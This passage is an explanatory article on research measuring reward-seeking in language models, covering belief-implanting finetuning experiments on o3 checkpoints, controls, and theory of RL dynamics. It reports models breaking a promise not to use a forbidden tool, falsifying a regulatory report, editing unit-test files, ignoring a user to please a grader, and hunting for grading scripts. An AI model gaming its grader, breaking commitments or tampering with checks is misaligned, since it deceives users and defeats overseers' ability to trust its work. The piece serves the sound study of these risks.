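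Meinke and other researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with OpenAI on a way to detect the second kind of case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A "grader" can be a reward model used in training, an evaluation script or a monitor. The definition covers models that value approval for itself and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding being changed.

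Højmark and colleagues found that models can see through a test that tells them in the prompt what the grader likes. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs before testing them.

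### How the beliefs were instilled

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning. They first wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. A language model extracted individual facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the tested model to predict these documents, as in ordinary pretraining. The documents described preferences but never showed an AI system acting on them, because otherwise the model might simply have copied the behaviour.

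An early version of the experiment failed because it instilled only one party's preference at a time. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader likes may assume that users like it too.

The final version puts two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want explicit loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, with equal amounts about each party. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

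gap = logit R(grader wants comprehensions) − logit R(users want comprehensions),

where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)]. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is then log 4 − log(2/3), or about 1.8. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers use this scale because a plain difference in percentages has little room to grow when a model nearly always or almost never writes comprehensions.

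The experiment compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law on code style. It tested preferences about three features of code, namely the use of comprehensions, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. These are matters of style with no right answer, so a model has no independent reason to resist either choice. Testing all six pairs of parties on each feature in both directions required 36 finetuned copies of each version of o3.

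### The grader's influence grew during training

The team used 14 sets of coding tasks to test four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement-learning run of o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over all the sets, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

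The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task called Broken Promises. On a set of realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks mixed with moral dilemmas, the gap grew for some pairs and was uncertain or slightly negative for others. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results differed, but the models may have recalled the documents less often in those last two settings.

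Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers ran the same experiment on honesty. In Broken Promises, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model needs the tool to complete its task. The researchers trained one copy on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other copy on documents stating the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

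| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any documents, so it did not learn to lie from documents saying that a grader wanted lies. The other copy changed much more. It mostly kept its word once it believed that honesty was rewarded, even though its documents said that the leadership preferred completion, so its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. Both beliefs made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, probably because honesty comes up often in all the documents.

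In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Controls

To test whether the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points on comprehensions. The results for the version trained to please users were less convincing, because it leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. However, the original model had already leaned that way, and training moved it towards users.

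The team ran a stronger check on two models it had not built. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train them on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

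The flat gaps between the other parties are a useful control for o3, but they don't rule out the possibility that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. Better absorption would widen the gap in a model that already favoured the grader, but it wouldn't create one in a model with no preference between users and EU law. The researchers examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gives later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents, and concluded that neither adequately accounts for the increase.

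### Reasons for caution

The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave. Finetuning on millions of tokens may change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models before and after.

The models' behavior without implanted beliefs fits the result less well. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%. If reward-seeking rose sharply between them, one might expect these rates to differ more. The tests may be too leading to pick up the change, or the change may be narrower than the belief experiment suggests.

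*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3. Checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning did not show the effect. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean a poor set-up.

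Other evidence suggests that o3 is not the only model aware of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model said nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the model's reward. The drop in reward is closer to what Turner's critics would predict, since it indicates that thoughts about the grader helped the model earn reward.

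### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If such thoughts exist at the start of training, the next question is when they spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an answer from population genetics. Under GRPO, a behaviour that appears in a share π of responses, with an average advantage Ā over the rest of its group, gains log-weight of

κη · π · Ā

per batch, where κη is a constant of the training recipe. If the behaviour earns g standard deviations more than the alternatives, it earns (1 − π)g more than the group's average, so the gain is proportional to π(1 − π)g. Rare behaviours therefore spread slowly at first, just as models were slow to learn grades they hardly ever gave. The report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward together predicted its later course better than frequency alone.

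In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It splits the change in how common a trait is into the contributions of different training pressures, so that researchers can measure each one. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

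An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar conclusion, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that training consists of 1,000 updates, spread evenly over some number of environments. In each environment, the model can follow a local habit or work out what the grader rewards, and it chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e raised to that strategy's score. Each local habit starts with a score of 0 and gains 0.02 per update in its own environment. Reward-seeking starts at −5, so the model initially chooses it less than 1% of the time. Its score rises by only 0.01 per update, but updates in every environment contribute to it.

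With one environment, the local habit ends at 20 and reward-seeking at 5, so the model almost never seeks reward. With ten environments, each local habit gets only 100 updates and ends at 2, while reward-seeking still ends at 5, so the model seeks reward about 95% of the time. The calculation leaves out the slow growth of rare behaviours, which would delay the change. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start with a lower probability and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough.

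This gives Turner's mechanism a different outcome. Reward still only reinforces what led to it, but if a way of thinking helps in every training environment, reward reinforces it in all of them. The framework could explain the rise in o3, but Højmark and colleagues did not test this because they did not vary the range of training environments.

The same reasoning applies to other general strategies, including useful ones like following instructions carefully. Whether reward-seeking outperforms them depends on how often the grader rewards something the instructions didn't ask for. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is just one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training. It adds that inoculation prompting may help aligned motivations compete. This technique changes the training instructions to permit a shortcut that the grader rewards, so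 that a model can take the shortcut without disobeying them.

### Following a grader and tampering with one

The o3 experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to follow its grader when the grader and its developers conflict. This counts against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which beliefs about reward play little part in what a trained policy does. It doesn't show that the model is a reward optimiser by Turner's published test. To meet that test, a model must, after ordinary training, choose a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, and it must also try to influence the signal itself.

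In one transcript, a user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user and aimed for an even number, but it did not alter the grader. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it may not be typical. Some o3 checkpoints also searched for grading scripts and read them, in up to a third of samples on the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Reading a script can help a model game it, but is not itself tampering.

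Models do tamper in other settings, as the coding agents did when they edited their evaluation scripts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit deliberately flawed environments, one of which involved reward tampering. The most direct link between tampering and reward-seeking comes from Redwood's two models, where training that rewarded edits to the tests made the models more responsive to graders. Nobody has shown the reverse, that a model which becomes responsive to graders through ordinary training goes on to edit them.

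It might not always do so. In the gridworld, the standard agent had an incentive to alter its reward function, but the agent that ignored future changes to the function did not. Both would have behaved differently if someone had changed what the function rewarded, and the o3 experiment tested only for that response. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, researchers would have to let a model alter its grader, and make it believe that the higher score would count and that nobody would punish the change.
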